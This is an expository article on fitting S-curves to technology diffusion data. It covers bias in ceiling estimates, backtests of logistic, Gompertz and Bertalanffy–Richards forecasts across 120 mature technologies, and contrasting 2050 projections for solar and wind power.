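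The two methods suit different kinds of error. Regression on the logits assumes that the scatter has a constant size σ on the logit scale. With σ = 0.1, the typical error is about 10% of Y while Y is far below the ceiling, so a count of 500 is off by about 50. Non-linear least squares assumes the same absolute error at every date. If the errors actually grow with Y, this method gives too much weight to the latest observations. If fifty yearly values grow exponentially at r = 0.3, the last five make up 95% of the sum of the squared values, so the other forty-five hardly affect the fit.

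### Ten thousand simulated records

In an Oxford thesis, Wagenvoort tested both methods on a simulated technology with a ceiling of 10,000, r = 0.3 per year and σ = 0.1 on the logit scale. Wagenvoort generated 10,000 records for each of many stopping points, from 1% to 95% of the ceiling. Each record contained fifty yearly observations.

When the records stopped at 5%, regression on the logits gave a median ceiling about 0.4 times the true one, and the middle half of its estimates ran from 0.2 to 0.55 times. Non-linear least squares gave a better median, about 0.7 times, but the middle half of its estimates ran from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling. A few runs gave ceilings so large that the average forecast was far too high, although the median forecast was too low.

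Underestimating the ceiling also makes the estimated inflection point too early. The true inflection point came about ten years after the last observation, but the median regression estimate put it only seven years after. The formula ln(0.4)/0.3 ≈ −3 gives this three-year difference. The forecast followed the true curve up to about 20% of the ceiling and then fell below the curve. The median estimate of r, however, was within 1% of the true value.

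The bias lasted until the records covered 30–40% of the curve. Longer records that stopped at the same stage reduced the scatter of the estimates but could not replace observations from later stages of growth. Wagenvoort found a similar bias with the Gompertz curve and with other kinds of noise.

Wagenvoort suggests that this bias helps explain Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a new technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The bias could explain some forecasts that analysts made by fitting curves. But most people who misjudge new technologies have never fitted a curve, so the bias is at best a small part of the explanation.

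The regression result is also puzzling, because a complete search should put about half the estimates, or slightly more, above the true ceiling. When the data are transformed using the true ceiling, the points scatter evenly around a straight line, so by chance they should bend upwards about as often as downwards. The search would straighten an upward bend by raising the ceiling and a downward bend by lowering it. By a rough calculation, about four runs in ten would reach the upper limit Wagenvoort set, 100 times the true ceiling. Yet the middle half of the reported estimates lies entirely below the true ceiling, and Wagenvoort notes that none exceeded twice its value.

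The bias may arise because the sum of squares barely changes over a huge range of ceilings, as Wagenvoort's own plots show, so a search that starts from a low ceiling may stop too soon. Wagenvoort regards the bias as a fundamental property of fitting incomplete S-curves, but when the data reach only 5% of the ceiling, some of it may come from the search program. The wide range from non-linear least squares is probably a better guide to how little the early data reveal about the ceiling.

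### Correcting the estimate

Wagenvoort's correction uses a parametric bootstrap, which measures a method's bias by applying the method to artificial data. An ordinary regression on the real record's logits gives first estimates of K, r, t₀ and σ. A computer then generates many artificial records with the same r, σ and number of observations but a known ceiling, stopping them at different stages of the curve. It fits each record in the same way and calculates, for each stage, the average ratio of the estimated ceiling to the true one.

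The forecaster must next decide which stage the real record has reached. To do this, the forecaster calculates the time between the last observation and the estimated inflection point, and finds the stage at which the artificial records have the same average gap. Dividing the first estimate of K by that stage's ratio gives the corrected ceiling. If the first estimate is 4,000 and the ratio is 0.4, the corrected ceiling is 10,000. A final regression with this ceiling gives new values of r, t₀ and σ.

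The choice of ceiling for the artificial records is arbitrary because multiplying Y and K by the same number leaves Y/(K − Y) unchanged. If the noise has a constant size on the logit scale, an estimate that is 60% too low for a ceiling of 100 will also be 60% too low for a ceiling of a million.

In tests with records that stopped at 5%, the correction moved the median estimate close to the true ceiling, and the middle half of the estimates ran from about 0.6 to 1.25 times the true value. That range is surprisingly narrow for data with so little information about K, but the tests had an advantage that a real forecaster lacks. The simulated technologies and the artificial records all had the same ceiling, 10,000, and Wagenvoort used this value to set the upper limit of the search. The shared ceiling should not matter in theory, but if the search depends on the size of the numbers it starts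 from, the correction could look better in these tests than it would in practice.

The correction also became less reliable when Wagenvoort doubled the noise to σ = 0.2. For records that stopped between 1% and 5%, the median corrected ceiling was only 0.3 to 0.8 times the true one. The artificial records use the estimated r and σ, so errors in those estimates carry over into the correction. Real records can be even noisier. Wagenvoort estimated σ at about 0.5 for the world's solar capacity.

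If the errors have a constant absolute size, the method becomes circular. An error of 100 units is small relative to a ceiling of 100,000 but large relative to one of 1,000, so the forecaster would need to know the ceiling to generate suitable artificial records. The method also assumes that the technology stays on one curve of a known shape. It can correct for a statistical bias, but not for a new subsidy, a better product or a Gompertz slowdown that the forecaster has mistaken for a logistic one.

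### Earlier evidence of low ceilings

Marketing researchers had already found a similar bias in the Bass model. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, noticed that the estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had already adopted the product. In records of twelve innovations, each 10% increase in observed adoption went with an increase of about 5% in the estimated ceiling and a fall of about 10% in q, the coefficient of imitation. A forecaster who refitted the model every year would keep getting a higher ceiling.

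Real markets can grow, so those records alone could not show that the early estimates were biased. Van den Bulte and Lilien therefore simulated data from the Bass model with a fixed ceiling, and found that the estimates changed by about the same amount. Under conditions typical of marketing studies, non-linear least squares could underestimate the ceiling by 20% and overestimate q by 30%. They attributed this to the data containing too little information to estimate that many constants. Adding more constants to fix possible faults in the model made the estimates for six innovations less stable.

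The stage of growth can explain much of the apparent conflict between the large error in q and Wagenvoort's nearly unbiased r. If a forecaster assumes a ceiling 20% too low for a logistic curve, the slope of the logit is only about 1% too steep at 5% of the true ceiling, but 33% too steep at half the true ceiling. A low estimate of K therefore distorts the estimated growth rate much more once adoption is well under way.

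Theodore Modis, who had been fitting logistic curves to computer sales since the 1980s, also warned that estimated ceilings can be too low. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), he advises trying several sets of weights for the observations and keeping the fit with the highest ceiling, "within reason". This moves the estimate in the right direction when the bias is downward, but the method doesn't determine how far to move it. Modis's own forecast for American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later.

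Modis defended that miss as smaller than the expected error, citing an earlier simulation study. For that study, *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Debecker and Modis fitted about 35,000 curves to simulated data and tabulated the errors. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and each observation is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. Modis later gave the confidence level as 95%. The rule applies only after the inflection point, when much of the growth is over. The tables also describe ordinary fits, so their confidence levels do not apply to a forecast chosen because it had the highest ceiling.

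Fits to the first 20% of a curve were much less certain. Debecker and Modis (2020), in *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19*, reprinted a graph from the original study in which a 10% lower growth rate could go with a ceiling twice as high. They found a similar relationship between growth rates and total cases in the first wave of the pandemic, and argued that slowing the virus had probably increased the number of infections. The simulation does not support that argument, because it showed only that errors in the two estimates tend to go together when the data are incomplete.

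### Fits that overshoot

A forecaster cannot just raise every estimate, because some fits give ceilings that are too high. Bemmaor and Lee studied simulated data and twelve real records in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (2002), using a more general model in which people differ in how inclined they are to buy. When adoption had a longer late tail than the Bass model allows, the estimated ceiling started high and fell as more data arrived. When the data were skewed the other way, it started low and rose, as Van den Bulte and Lilien had found. The direction of the error depends partly on how the true curve differs from the fitted one, which a forecaster cannot tell from early data.

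Noise can also make a forecaster overestimate the ceiling, even with the right curve. In Wagenvoort's simulations with only twenty observations and σ = 0.5, the median estimated ceiling was too high at every stage, including when growth had reached 95% of the true ceiling. Keeping the highest of several fits, as Modis advised, would make such errors worse.

Better fitting methods can't supply information that the observations lack. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier animated a least-squares fit to noisy points from an S-curve and found that it settled on the true curve only once growth began to level off. She recommended using knowledge about the system. A count of suitable roofs, for example, would indicate the maximum number of rooftop solar installations much better than the first few years of sales. In *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, Tankwa (2026)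 warns that forecasters are especially prone to overconfidence when they fit curves to technologies in their formative phase. Where no direct count of the market exists, the histories of older technologies can help narrow the range of plausible curves. Wagenvoort and colleagues developed this approach into a Bayesian forecasting method.

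## 120 mature technologies: which curve fits and which forecasts

Older technologies can guide a forecast only if their records run from the first uses to the levelling off. Wagenvoort and colleagues therefore collected records of technologies that had nearly finished growing, asked whether one curve described them all, and tested which curve would have forecast them best. They concluded that the shapes are "remarkably universal" and that a Bertalanffy–Richards curve with β = 2/3 forecasts better than the popular alternatives. Their results support this only in part, because the Bertalanffy–Richards curve did best overall for forecasts made when a technology had reached only 5% of its ceiling, but the Gompertz curve made smaller errors on average in later forecasts.

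### Choosing the records

They began with 1,362 records from research databases, government statistics and industry sources, covering 339 technologies. They first cut off any final decline, as when steamships gave way to motor ships, because an S-curve cannot describe it. They then dropped 404 records with fewer than ten observations, 290 that had not passed 80% of their estimated ceiling, and 211 with fewer than five observations below 35% of that ceiling. Keeping one record per technology removed another 302. They rejected 34 more because the levelling off was doubtful, the data were erratic or the record did not measure a technology. Finally, they dropped the record for polio vaccination in India because it nearly duplicated that of another vaccine.

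The remaining 120 include canals, kidney transplants, nuclear weapons, phone subscriptions and the monasteries of twelfth-century Europe. Of these records, 42 measure a share, such as the percentage of households with internet access, and 78 measure an absolute amount, such as tonnes of cement. Some technologies have more than one record. Three track hybrid corn, one of them based on Ryan and Gross's interviews in Iowa, and three track ammonia production.

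To apply the 80% rule, the researchers estimated each technology's ceiling by fitting a Bertalanffy–Richards curve to its whole record, with β free to vary. The choice of curve could determine whether a technology that is still growing slowly qualifies, though it hardly matters for one that has plainly levelled off. However, changing the limit to 70% or 90% gave similar results.

### Putting the records on one curve

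Canals and mobile phones differ in their units, dates and speed of growth. To compare them, Wagenvoort and colleagues divided each record by its ceiling and measured time in units that depend on its growth rate. With y = Y/K and τ = r(t − t₀), the Bertalanffy–Richards curve becomes

y = 1/(1 + e^(−βτ))^(1/β)

The rescaled equation no longer contains K, r or t₀, so if every technology has the same β, the rescaled records should lie on one curve, apart from noise. For example, with β = 2/3, a technology with r = 0.1 per year and t₀ = 1900 should be at 54% of its ceiling in 1910, and one with r = 0.5 per year and t₀ = 1990 should be at 54% in 1992, because τ = 1 in both cases.

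Growth rates varied widely. With β = 2/3, the climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 5.9/r years. That is 28 years at r = 0.21, the median outside information and communication technology, and about 137 years at r = 0.043, the slowest rate in the set. The ten information and communication technologies had a median r of 0.34, but a group that small could differ that much by chance. Newer technologies also grew faster, and r roughly doubled for every seventy years later that a technology started. The 80% rule may explain some of that trend, because slow technologies introduced recently have not had time to mature.

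In an earlier version of the study, the common curve explained 93% of the variance in the rescaled records. But each record had its own K, r and t₀ fitted before the comparison, and that much adjustment makes most smooth S-shaped records look alike. Fisher and Pry had put seventeen substitutions on a single logistic curve in much the same way. Among the 120 technologies, the logistic, Gompertz and Bertalanffy–Richards curves all explained more than 90% of the variance in the typical record after the logit transform or its equivalent. The fits are good evidence that these technologies grew along S-curves, but little evidence for one S-curve over another.

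### Is β really two-thirds?

When the researchers estimated β separately for each technology, the values were scattered, with a median of 1.28 and a mean of 11.6. Slightly more than half were above 1, which would put the inflection point above half the ceiling. But short, noisy records give poor estimates of β. To measure the error, the researchers generated artificial versions of the 120 records, all with the same known β, and estimated β from them.

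The table compares the artificial estimates with the real ones. A low p-value means the two sets differ by more than chance would easily explain. The last column leaves out estimates of 2.41 or more.

| | Median estimate of β | Mean estimate of β | p-value, all estimates | p-value, estimates below 2.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 1.28 | 11.6 | – | – |
| Artificial, β = 1/2 | 0.57 | 7.9 | below 0.0001 | 0.10 |
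| Artificial, β = 2/3 | 0.72 | 8.6 | 0.0006 | 0.38 |
| Artificial, β = 1 | 1.04 | 10.7 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Artificial, β = 1.28 | 1.32 | 12.7 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Even when every artificial technology had the same β, a few enormous estimates pulled the mean far above the true value. The scatter in the real estimates therefore does not rule out a common β. But a β of 1.28 fits the full set of estimates best, while 2/3 is clearly inconsistent with it and fits best only when the high estimates are removed. In a third comparison, of typical growth rates at each stage of growth, a β of about 0.35 fitted best.

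Wagenvoort and colleagues chose β = 2/3 as a compromise, arguing partly that estimates of β tend to be too high. This bias raises the mean estimate but barely changes the median. Artificial records with β = 2/3 gave a median estimate of 0.72, which is much too low to explain the median of 1.28 from the real records.

The forecasts support β = 2/3 better. Values of 1/2 and 1 gave similar but slightly worse results, while 1/3 and 3/2 were significantly worse. Letting each technology have its own β left the typical error about the same but made the forecast ranges less reliable. The value 2/3 is best treated as a useful setting rather than a measured constant, because anything from 1/2 to 1 would do nearly as well. Across that range, the inflection point moves only from 44% to 50% of the ceiling.

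### From a record to a forecast

Real records wander around any smooth curve, so the forecasting method includes random shocks. It adds them after a transform that generalizes the logit:

(1/β) ln[(K/Y)^β − 1] = −r(t − t₀) + σ(ε_t + 0.8ε_(t−1))

Each ε is an independent draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Because 80% of each shock carries over into the next year, an unusually good year tends to be followed by another good one. For the typical technology, σ was about 0.28 over the main part of its growth. Y therefore varies by about 31% when it is at 5% of the ceiling, 13% at half the ceiling and 2% at nine-tenths. The researchers acknowledge that the model understates how much real technologies fluctuate near their ceilings.

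The forecast is Bayesian, like the estimate of how many milu deer the Dongting wetland can hold. The method divides each record by its latest value, so that K becomes a multiple of the present level. It then combines the data with a prior, which describes how plausible different values are before the data are considered. The prior for K covers a wide range above the present level, with 36 times that level as the most likely value. The priors for r, σ and t₀ are also broad, and all the priors are the same for every technology.

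Next, the computer draws a million combinations of K, r, t₀ and σ, favouring those that are plausible under the prior and fit the record well. It keeps every hundredth one. For each of these 10,000 combinations, it extends the curve from the latest observation and adds random shocks. The median of these paths at any date is the point forecast, and the middle 90% form the 90% range.

Simulated fits to early data produced low ceilings. The prior counters this by keeping high ceilings in the forecast unless the data make them unlikely. The drawback is that a forecast from the first 1% of growth mostly reflects the prior.

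### The backtests

Wagenvoort and colleagues tested the method by hiding the later part of each record and forecasting it from the earlier part. They forecast from the points where a technology had reached 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of its ceiling. Only 68 technologies had the required five observations by the 5% point, while all 120 had them by the 50% point.

The next table shows the errors of forecasts made at 5%. Each figure is the factor by which the median technology's forecast was too high or too low, so 2 means the forecast was double or half the actual value. The columns show the stage the technology had actually reached on the date being forecast.

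| Curve | 10% of ceiling | 25% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertalanffy–Richards (β = 2/3) | 1.45 | 2.48 | 2.78 | 2.73 | 2.38 |
| Logistic | 1.58 | 2.81 | 3.39 | 3.35 | 2.58 |
| Gompertz | 1.41 | 2.23 | 2.98 | 3.61 | 3.23 |

The Bertalanffy–Richards curve had smaller errors than the logistic at every stage. The Gompertz curve was slightly better up to 25% of the ceiling but worse after that. Its forecasts were also much too low, with a median of 53% of the actual value across all dates.

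These figures do not quite support the study's headline claim that forecasts from 5% are typically accurate to within a factor of two. The researchers measured errors as the natural logarithm of the ratio between forecast and outcome. An error of 1 on that scale is a factor of 2.7, but they seem to have read it as 100%, or a factor of two. Averaged over all later stages, the typical Bertalanffy–Richards error was 0.90, a factor of about 2.5. Grouping the forecasts by years ahead gives factors of roughly 2.0 to 2.5 up to thirty years. The August 2026 version of the study repeats the claim.

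An error of 2.5 is still respectable for a forecast made when a technology has reached 5% of its ceiling, sometimes many decades ahead. But 2.5 is the median, so the error was larger for half the technologies.

Later forecasts were more accurate, and the ranking of the curves changed. The next table gives the typical error factor averaged over all later stages and, in brackets, the median forecast as a percentage of the actual value.

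| Forecast made at | Bertalanffy–Richards | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of ceiling | 2.46 (93%) | 2.86 (98%) | 2.75 (53%) |
| 10% | 2.05 (107%) | 2.16 (122%) | 1.88 (72%) |
| 25% | 1.75 (112%) | 1.88 (116%) | 1.46 (88%) |
| 50% | 1.40 (135%) | 1.62 (127%) | 1.30 (113%) |

The Gompertz curve had the smallest average error in forecasts made from 10% onwards. Wagenvoort and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to forecast too low, which happens to offset errors in the other direction. That may explain the result at 10%, but it cannot explain the result at 50%, where the Gompertz curve forecast too high, though by less than the other two curves.

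The prior is a likelier reason for the high forecasts at that stage. When a technology is at half its ceiling, the true K is twice the present level, but the prior gives a probability of only about 0.04% to a K that low. The data usually outweigh most of this effect, but some upward bias could remain. The same problem may explain why, near the end of growth, Bertalanffy–Richards forecasts made at 5% of the ceiling were oddly more accurate than those made at 10% or 25%. At 5%, the true K is twenty times the present level, which is quite plausible under the prior.

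A prior suited to the technology's approximate stage of growth substantially reduced the errors of forecasts made at 5%. A forecaster might judge that stage by looking for a slowdown in the record so far. In the backtest, the researchers knew the stage from the complete record, but a real forecaster could mistake a temporary slowdown for the approach to a ceiling.

The Bass curve did badly, with forecasts far too low and ranges very unreliable. To make the comparison fair, the researchers set q/p, the ratio of imitation to innovation, at 14, which puts the inflection point at 46% of the ceiling, as in their preferred curve. But they reused the prior designed for the other curves. That prior puts t₀ at least five years after the first observation, while in their Bass formula t₀ is the launch date, when Y is zero. If they left the prior unchanged, the test assumed that people were using each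 technology before its launch. The researchers drew no strong conclusion about the Bass model, and this result is too weak to outweigh its successes with consumer goods.

### How reliable were the ranges?

A planner also needs to know how wrong a forecast might be. If the forecast ranges are reliable, about 10% of outcomes should fall below the tenth percentile, half below the median, and so on. Wagenvoort and colleagues measured the largest gap between these expected percentages and the actual ones. For forecasts made at 5%, this gap was 30 percentage points with the Bertalanffy–Richards curve, 25 with the logistic and 60 with the Gompertz. More technologies than expected grew beyond the upper end of the Bertalanffy–Richards ranges.

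They corrected this by stretching the ranges, especially upwards, without moving the median. For a forecast made at 5%, an upper limit of three times the median becomes 8.3 times, and a lower limit of a third of the median becomes a little over a fifth. The largest gap then fell to 14 points for the Bertalanffy–Richards curve. When they calculated the stretching separately for each curve, the largest gap fell to 10 points for the logistic and 38 for the Gompertz. The Gompertz curve therefore gives good point forecasts from 10% or 25% but poor estimates of the risk.

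After stretching, the logistic ranges were slightly more reliable than the Bertalanffy–Richards ones, except for forecasts made at 50%. But they needed much more stretching at 5%, and the amount depended more on which technologies were in the sample. For the Bertalanffy–Richards curve, the researchers also left out one technology at a time, recalculated the stretching from the rest, and applied it to the one left out. Reliability hardly changed, which is good evidence that the correction works for other technologies of the same kind.

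### Why an average can look like a Gompertz curve

A Gompertz curve's relative growth rate falls by the same percentage every year, while a logistic or Bertalanffy–Richards curve has nearly constant relative growth at first. Averaging several technologies can hide this difference. The table shows relative growth rates, in percent per year, for three logistic technologies that all start at 0.25% of their ceilings, with r = 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15.

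| Year | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 59.9 | 30.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Medium | 29.9 | 28.6 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Slow | 15.0 | 14.8 | 14.3 | 12.3 | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| Average | 34.9 | 24.5 | 9.8 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The slow technology's growth rate barely changes for twenty years. The average growth rate of the three technologies has no such flat period, because the fast technology stops growing first, then the medium one. From year 10, the average roughly halves every decade, much like the growth rate of a Gompertz curve, although none of the three technologies follows one.

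Wagenvoort and colleagues found the same effect in 120 artificial technologies that followed Bertalanffy–Richards curves with different speeds and dates. Noise strengthened the effect because they averaged the logarithms of the growth rates, and underestimating a rate changes its logarithm more than overestimating it by the same amount. An analyst could therefore choose the Gompertz curve for pooled data even if it described none of the individual technologies.

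Separate records are a better test. The researchers fitted each curve only to the data above 5% of the ceiling, then checked whether it also matched the earlier data. The Gompertz curve systematically missed the earlier data most often and the Bertalanffy–Richards curve least often, though the Gompertz fit some technologies better than the logistic did. The researchers also added eleven energy records to the 120 and looked for changes in the growth rate during the first 10% of growth. They found no significant change in 89% of cases, as expected if early growth is exponential. This is weaker evidence because some records had only five observations at that stage, enough to reveal only a large change.

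The group had earlier favoured the Gompertz curve. Doyne Farmer, one of the four researchers, gave a seminar at the Santa Fe Institute on an analysis of 47 technologies, in which the Gompertz curve explained, on average, more than half the variance in how far the technologies had spread at the point of fastest growth. The seminar's summary also called the S-curves "remarkably universal". The group reached the same conclusion with two different formulas, so it probably concerns S-curves in general more than either formula.

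### Testing the claim of universality

The choice of records limits the claim most, because it excluded technologies that failed early or are still growing without a visible slowdown. The researchers repeated their tests after restoring 34 of the excluded records and got similar results, but those records had already passed the 80% rule. They also deleted some disturbances from the records they kept, which a forecaster cannot do for future wars or crises. The deletions included American bauxite production in 1942–44 and South Korea's gold reserves before the financial crisis of 1997.

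Wagenvoort and colleagues accept that their results apply only to technologies that follow S-curves. But a forecaster at 5% does not know whether the technology will follow one, or even that it is at 5%. Tankwa warns that careless use of S-curves can turn uncertain and politically contested changes into "stories of inevitability". A sample of completed successes makes that mistake easier, because every technology in it reached its ceiling.

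When a technology's growth falters, the median forecast can be far too high, as it was for nuclear power. The main set measures nuclear power as a share of world energy, but the researchers also tested their method on the amount of energy it supplies. Their median forecast for 2024, based on data up to 1974, was about 11,000 terawatt-hours of useful energy (the part of energy that does useful work). The actual figure was about 2,500, which was within the 95% range but near the bottom.

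For gas and hydropower, the forecasts were too low instead. Their shares of the world's useful energy changed little over the last thirty years of the test, but the amounts grew with total energy use and rose above the forecast ranges. When the researchers let the ceiling grow by 2% a year, the forecasts were close. However, they chose that rate from the historical growth of energy use, including the years they were forecasting, so this is not a fair test of what a forecaster could have predicted at the time.

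*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that growth is not logistic once intensity of use is included. The 120 technologies do not refute this, because although many of the records measure amounts used, the 80% rule removes any amount that keeps rising. The paper also found that countries differ about five times as much in their typical level of adoption as in income per person, so a world total that follows a smooth S-curve can still be a poor guide to any one country.

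The researchers also based some of the method's settings on the records they then forecast, which gave it an advantage. They chose β and the carry-over of shocks using all 120 complete records, and checked the prior on the same set. Each technology has little influence on numbers estimated from so many, so the advantage is probably small. It could still affect the close comparison between curves, because the logistic and Gompertz curves used a prior that the researchers had developed for the Bertalanffy–Richards curve.

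The researchers' own benchmark gives the clearest evidence against strict universality. They generated 100 artificial versions of the dataset in which every technology followed a Bertalanffy–Richards curve with β = 2/3, and forecast those too. For forecasts made at 5% of the ceiling, the errors on real technologies were at first within the range of the artificial ones. They exceeded that range from about 15% of the ceiling until growth was nearly complete, so real technologies differ from the model by more than its random shocks can explain.

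Part of the excess error comes from underestimating the growth rate, r. In forecasts made at 5%, the estimated r was typically about 75% of the value fitted to the complete record, compared with 94% for the artificial technologies. When r was set 25% too low in a simulation and the ceiling was known exactly, errors rose and then fell, as in the real backtests. But the error at half the ceiling was a factor of 1.5, compared with 2.8 for the real technologies, so a better estimate of r would remove only part of the excess.

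## Solar and wind power: two readings of the same growth

Wagenvoort and colleagues also applied their method to solar and wind power, which are still far from mature. They expect solar power to supply about as much useful energy in 2050 as the world consumes today. A second group, led from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, looked at much the same growth using the records of individual countries. They expect solar to supply about a fifth of the world's electricity in 2050. Both groups published in 2026.

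Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), an annual report from an energy think tank, puts solar generation at 256 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2015 and 2,778 TWh in 2025. Output rose by 30% in 2025, and solar's share of the world's electricity went from about 6.9% in 2024 to 8.8% in 2025. The long-range forecasts use petawatt-hours (PWh), each equal to 1,000 TWh. The world generated about 32 PWh from all sources in 2025.

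### The forecast from the world total

Wagenvoort and colleagues extrapolated the world totals to 2050. They forecast a median of about 85 PWh a year from solar, with a 90% interval from 18 to 290 PWh, and between 4 and 17 PWh from wind. The earlier version in Wagenvoort's thesis had a similar solar median, 80 PWh, but a wider interval, from 13 to 470 PWh.

The solar interval is so wide because solar output is still growing almost exponentially, and growth at that stage reveals little about the ceiling. The thesis put the 2024 output, 1.9 PWh of useful energy, at between 0.3% and 14% of its eventual level, which implies a ceiling between roughly 14 and 630 PWh. At around 30% growth a year, solar could approach all but the highest of these ceilings by 2050, so the forecast for that year is nearly as uncertain as the ceiling itself. The lower end is firmer, because a much lower ceiling would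 already have slowed growth noticeably. The researchers also widened their ranges most at the upper end after the backtests.

Wind's growth rate has begun to fall, which narrows the range of plausible ceilings. The thesis estimated that wind had reached 12–63% of its ceiling, with a median of 43%, and gave a median forecast of about 5 PWh in 2050, a little over twice the 2024 output. On a Bertalanffy–Richards curve with β = 2/3, growth is fastest at 46% of the ceiling, so at the median estimate, wind's yearly gains would soon peak and then shrink. Even so, the thesis gave wind a 2.5% chance of exceeding 40 PWh.

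These forecasts use a constant ceiling, although the world's energy use has been growing by about 2% a year. Wagenvoort argued that this hardly matters beside solar's 30% growth. A constant ceiling is a riskier assumption for wind, which is much closer to its ceiling in the model. Growth of 2% a year would raise that ceiling by two-thirds between 2024 and 2050.

The solar forecast is far above most others. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) collected 1,837 energy scenarios for its last full assessment, and their typical figure for solar in 2050 was 7.7 PWh. Wagenvoort supported the higher figure with separate cost forecasts, in which solar electricity falls to $8 per megawatt-hour by 2050 and wind only to $35.

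### Steady growth in individual countries

In *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) argue that the growth of wind and solar power fits neither continued acceleration nor an early slowdown. In the national records they studied, each technology first grows erratically, then takes off and accelerates briefly, until it supplies only about 3% of a country's electricity. Its share then grows for a long time at an uneven but roughly steady rate of about 0.7 percentage points a year. At that rate, a country needs about ten years to go from 3% to 10%.

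The speed varies widely between countries. The middle half gained between 0.4 and 1.5 points a year from wind, and between 0.3 and 1.9 from solar. The group calls the average over this phase the "cruising speed", and it is usually below the first peak. *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, had already identified countries where growth had stabilized after the initial acceleration.

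European wind farms provide the longest records. In *Re-accelerating wind power in Europe*, Vetier and Vinichenko (2026) examined the 18 largest countries of the European Union over four decades and found that onshore wind departed strongly from an S-curve in 16 of them. The first acceleration typically ended when onshore wind supplied 4% of electricity, as governments withdrew or weakened their support. In 13 countries growth later accelerated again, often after a government restored support, and the new peaks were about as high as the first. The sustained growth rate, or "cruising speed", was about a quarter below the peak.

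In most of these countries, each new wave of building was no faster than the last, even though costs were falling. That supports the steady-growth view, at least for wind. As wind farms grow in number, they need more land, grid connections and local consent, which can offset the benefit of cheaper turbines. Solar panels may be different, since their cost has fallen further and people can install them on roofs.

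The group looks for renewed growth by refitting a logistic curve to a country's record as each year's data is added. If the latest output is more than half the estimated ceiling in one fit but less than half of a higher estimate in a later fit, the apparent slowdown was temporary.

Estimates of the fastest yearly gain, rK/4, are more stable than estimates of the ceiling, K. A logistic with K = 20% and r = 0.2 per year has a peak gain of one percentage point a year, and so does one with K = 40% and r = 0.1. A few years of nearly straight growth can therefore show the peak gain while leaving the ceiling uncertain by a factor of two. In backtests, measures of this kind gave better forecasts than year-on-year trends or fitted S-curve constants. The highest yearly gains in the leading countries also gave a reliable upper limit on the gain for the world as a whole.

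### How steady countries can produce fast world growth

World output can accelerate for decades even if no single country's output does. Suppose twenty countries use equal amounts of electricity, and solar power's share in each rises by one percentage point a year once it has taken off there. One country takes off at the start, and the number of growing countries doubles every five years until it reaches sixteen. The last four join in year 25.

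| Year | Countries growing over the previous five years | Solar share of world electricity (%) | Average yearly growth of that share over the five years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.25 | – |
| 10 | 2 | 0.75 | 25 |
| 15 | 4 | 1.75 | 18 |
| 20 | 8 | 3.75 | 16 |
| 25 | 16 | 7.75 | 16 |
| 30 | 20 | 12.75 | 10 |
| 35 | 20 | 17.75 | 7 |
| 40 | 20 | 22.75 | 5 |

The world share grows almost exponentially from year 10 to year 25, so the world total alone shows little sign of a limit. Continuing the growth of the last five of those years would give a share of 68% in year 40. The actual share is 23%, because the acceleration came from new countries and there are none left. The world share also never rises by more than one percentage point a year, because its gain is an average of the national gains. The fastest countries can therefore set a limit for the whole world.

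Real countries differ in size, and a few large ones can dominate the total. China accounted for more than half of the growth in solar output in 2025, so a policy change there can outweigh take-offs in dozens of smaller countries.

In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues forecast world growth from national records using a model called PROLONG. For each technology, it simulates 13,000 artificial worlds of 150 countries. Each country takes off at its own date and follows either one logistic curve or the sum of two, which represents a pause and a second wave. The model then fits logistic curves to only the early years of the simulated national records. A random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, learns how those early fits relate to each world's eventual growth. Given the real national records, it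 produces a range of growth rates and peak gains for the real world.

The table shows the resulting projections as percentages of world electricity, with the 5th to 95th percentiles in brackets.

| | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 13.4 (11.5–16.7) | 22.8 (15.1–33.6) | 25.6 (16.1–47.1) |
| Solar | 12.3 (8.5–18.1) | 19.6 (9.7–35.4) | 20.8 (9.8–46.5) |

PROLONG did well in backtests. Its median forecasts for 2023, made from data up to 2015, were 7.8% for onshore wind and 4.8% for solar, and the actual shares were 7% and 5.3%. An exponential fitted to the world total gave 13% and 12%, while a logistic gave 5% and 1.5%. However, Jakhmola and colleagues tried three versions of the model for each technology and kept the one that did best in such tests, so the results somewhat overstate its accuracy. They compared PROLONG with simple fits to the world total and with sums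 of national logistic curves, but not with the Oxford group's Bayesian method.

The solar projection for 2050 also depends less on the steady-growth finding than it seems to. PROLONG's final world path is a logistic curve, with a ceiling calculated from the growth rate and the peak gain. The researchers warn against treating that ceiling as a firm estimate. It is about 21% for the median solar path, so the share barely rises after 2040. If the share instead kept growing by 0.7 percentage points a year through the 2040s, it would reach about 27%.

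### Where the disagreement comes from

The Oxford group expects far more solar power than the Chalmers group does, and much less wind power. If world electricity generation doubles to about 63 PWh by 2050, PROLONG's medians amount to 13 PWh from solar and 16 PWh from onshore wind, while the Oxford medians are about 85 and 5. The Oxford method follows each technology's recent growth rate, and solar's growth has hardly slowed while wind's has. The Chalmers group treats wind's slower growth as the start of a long steady phase, and expects solar to enter the same phase soon.

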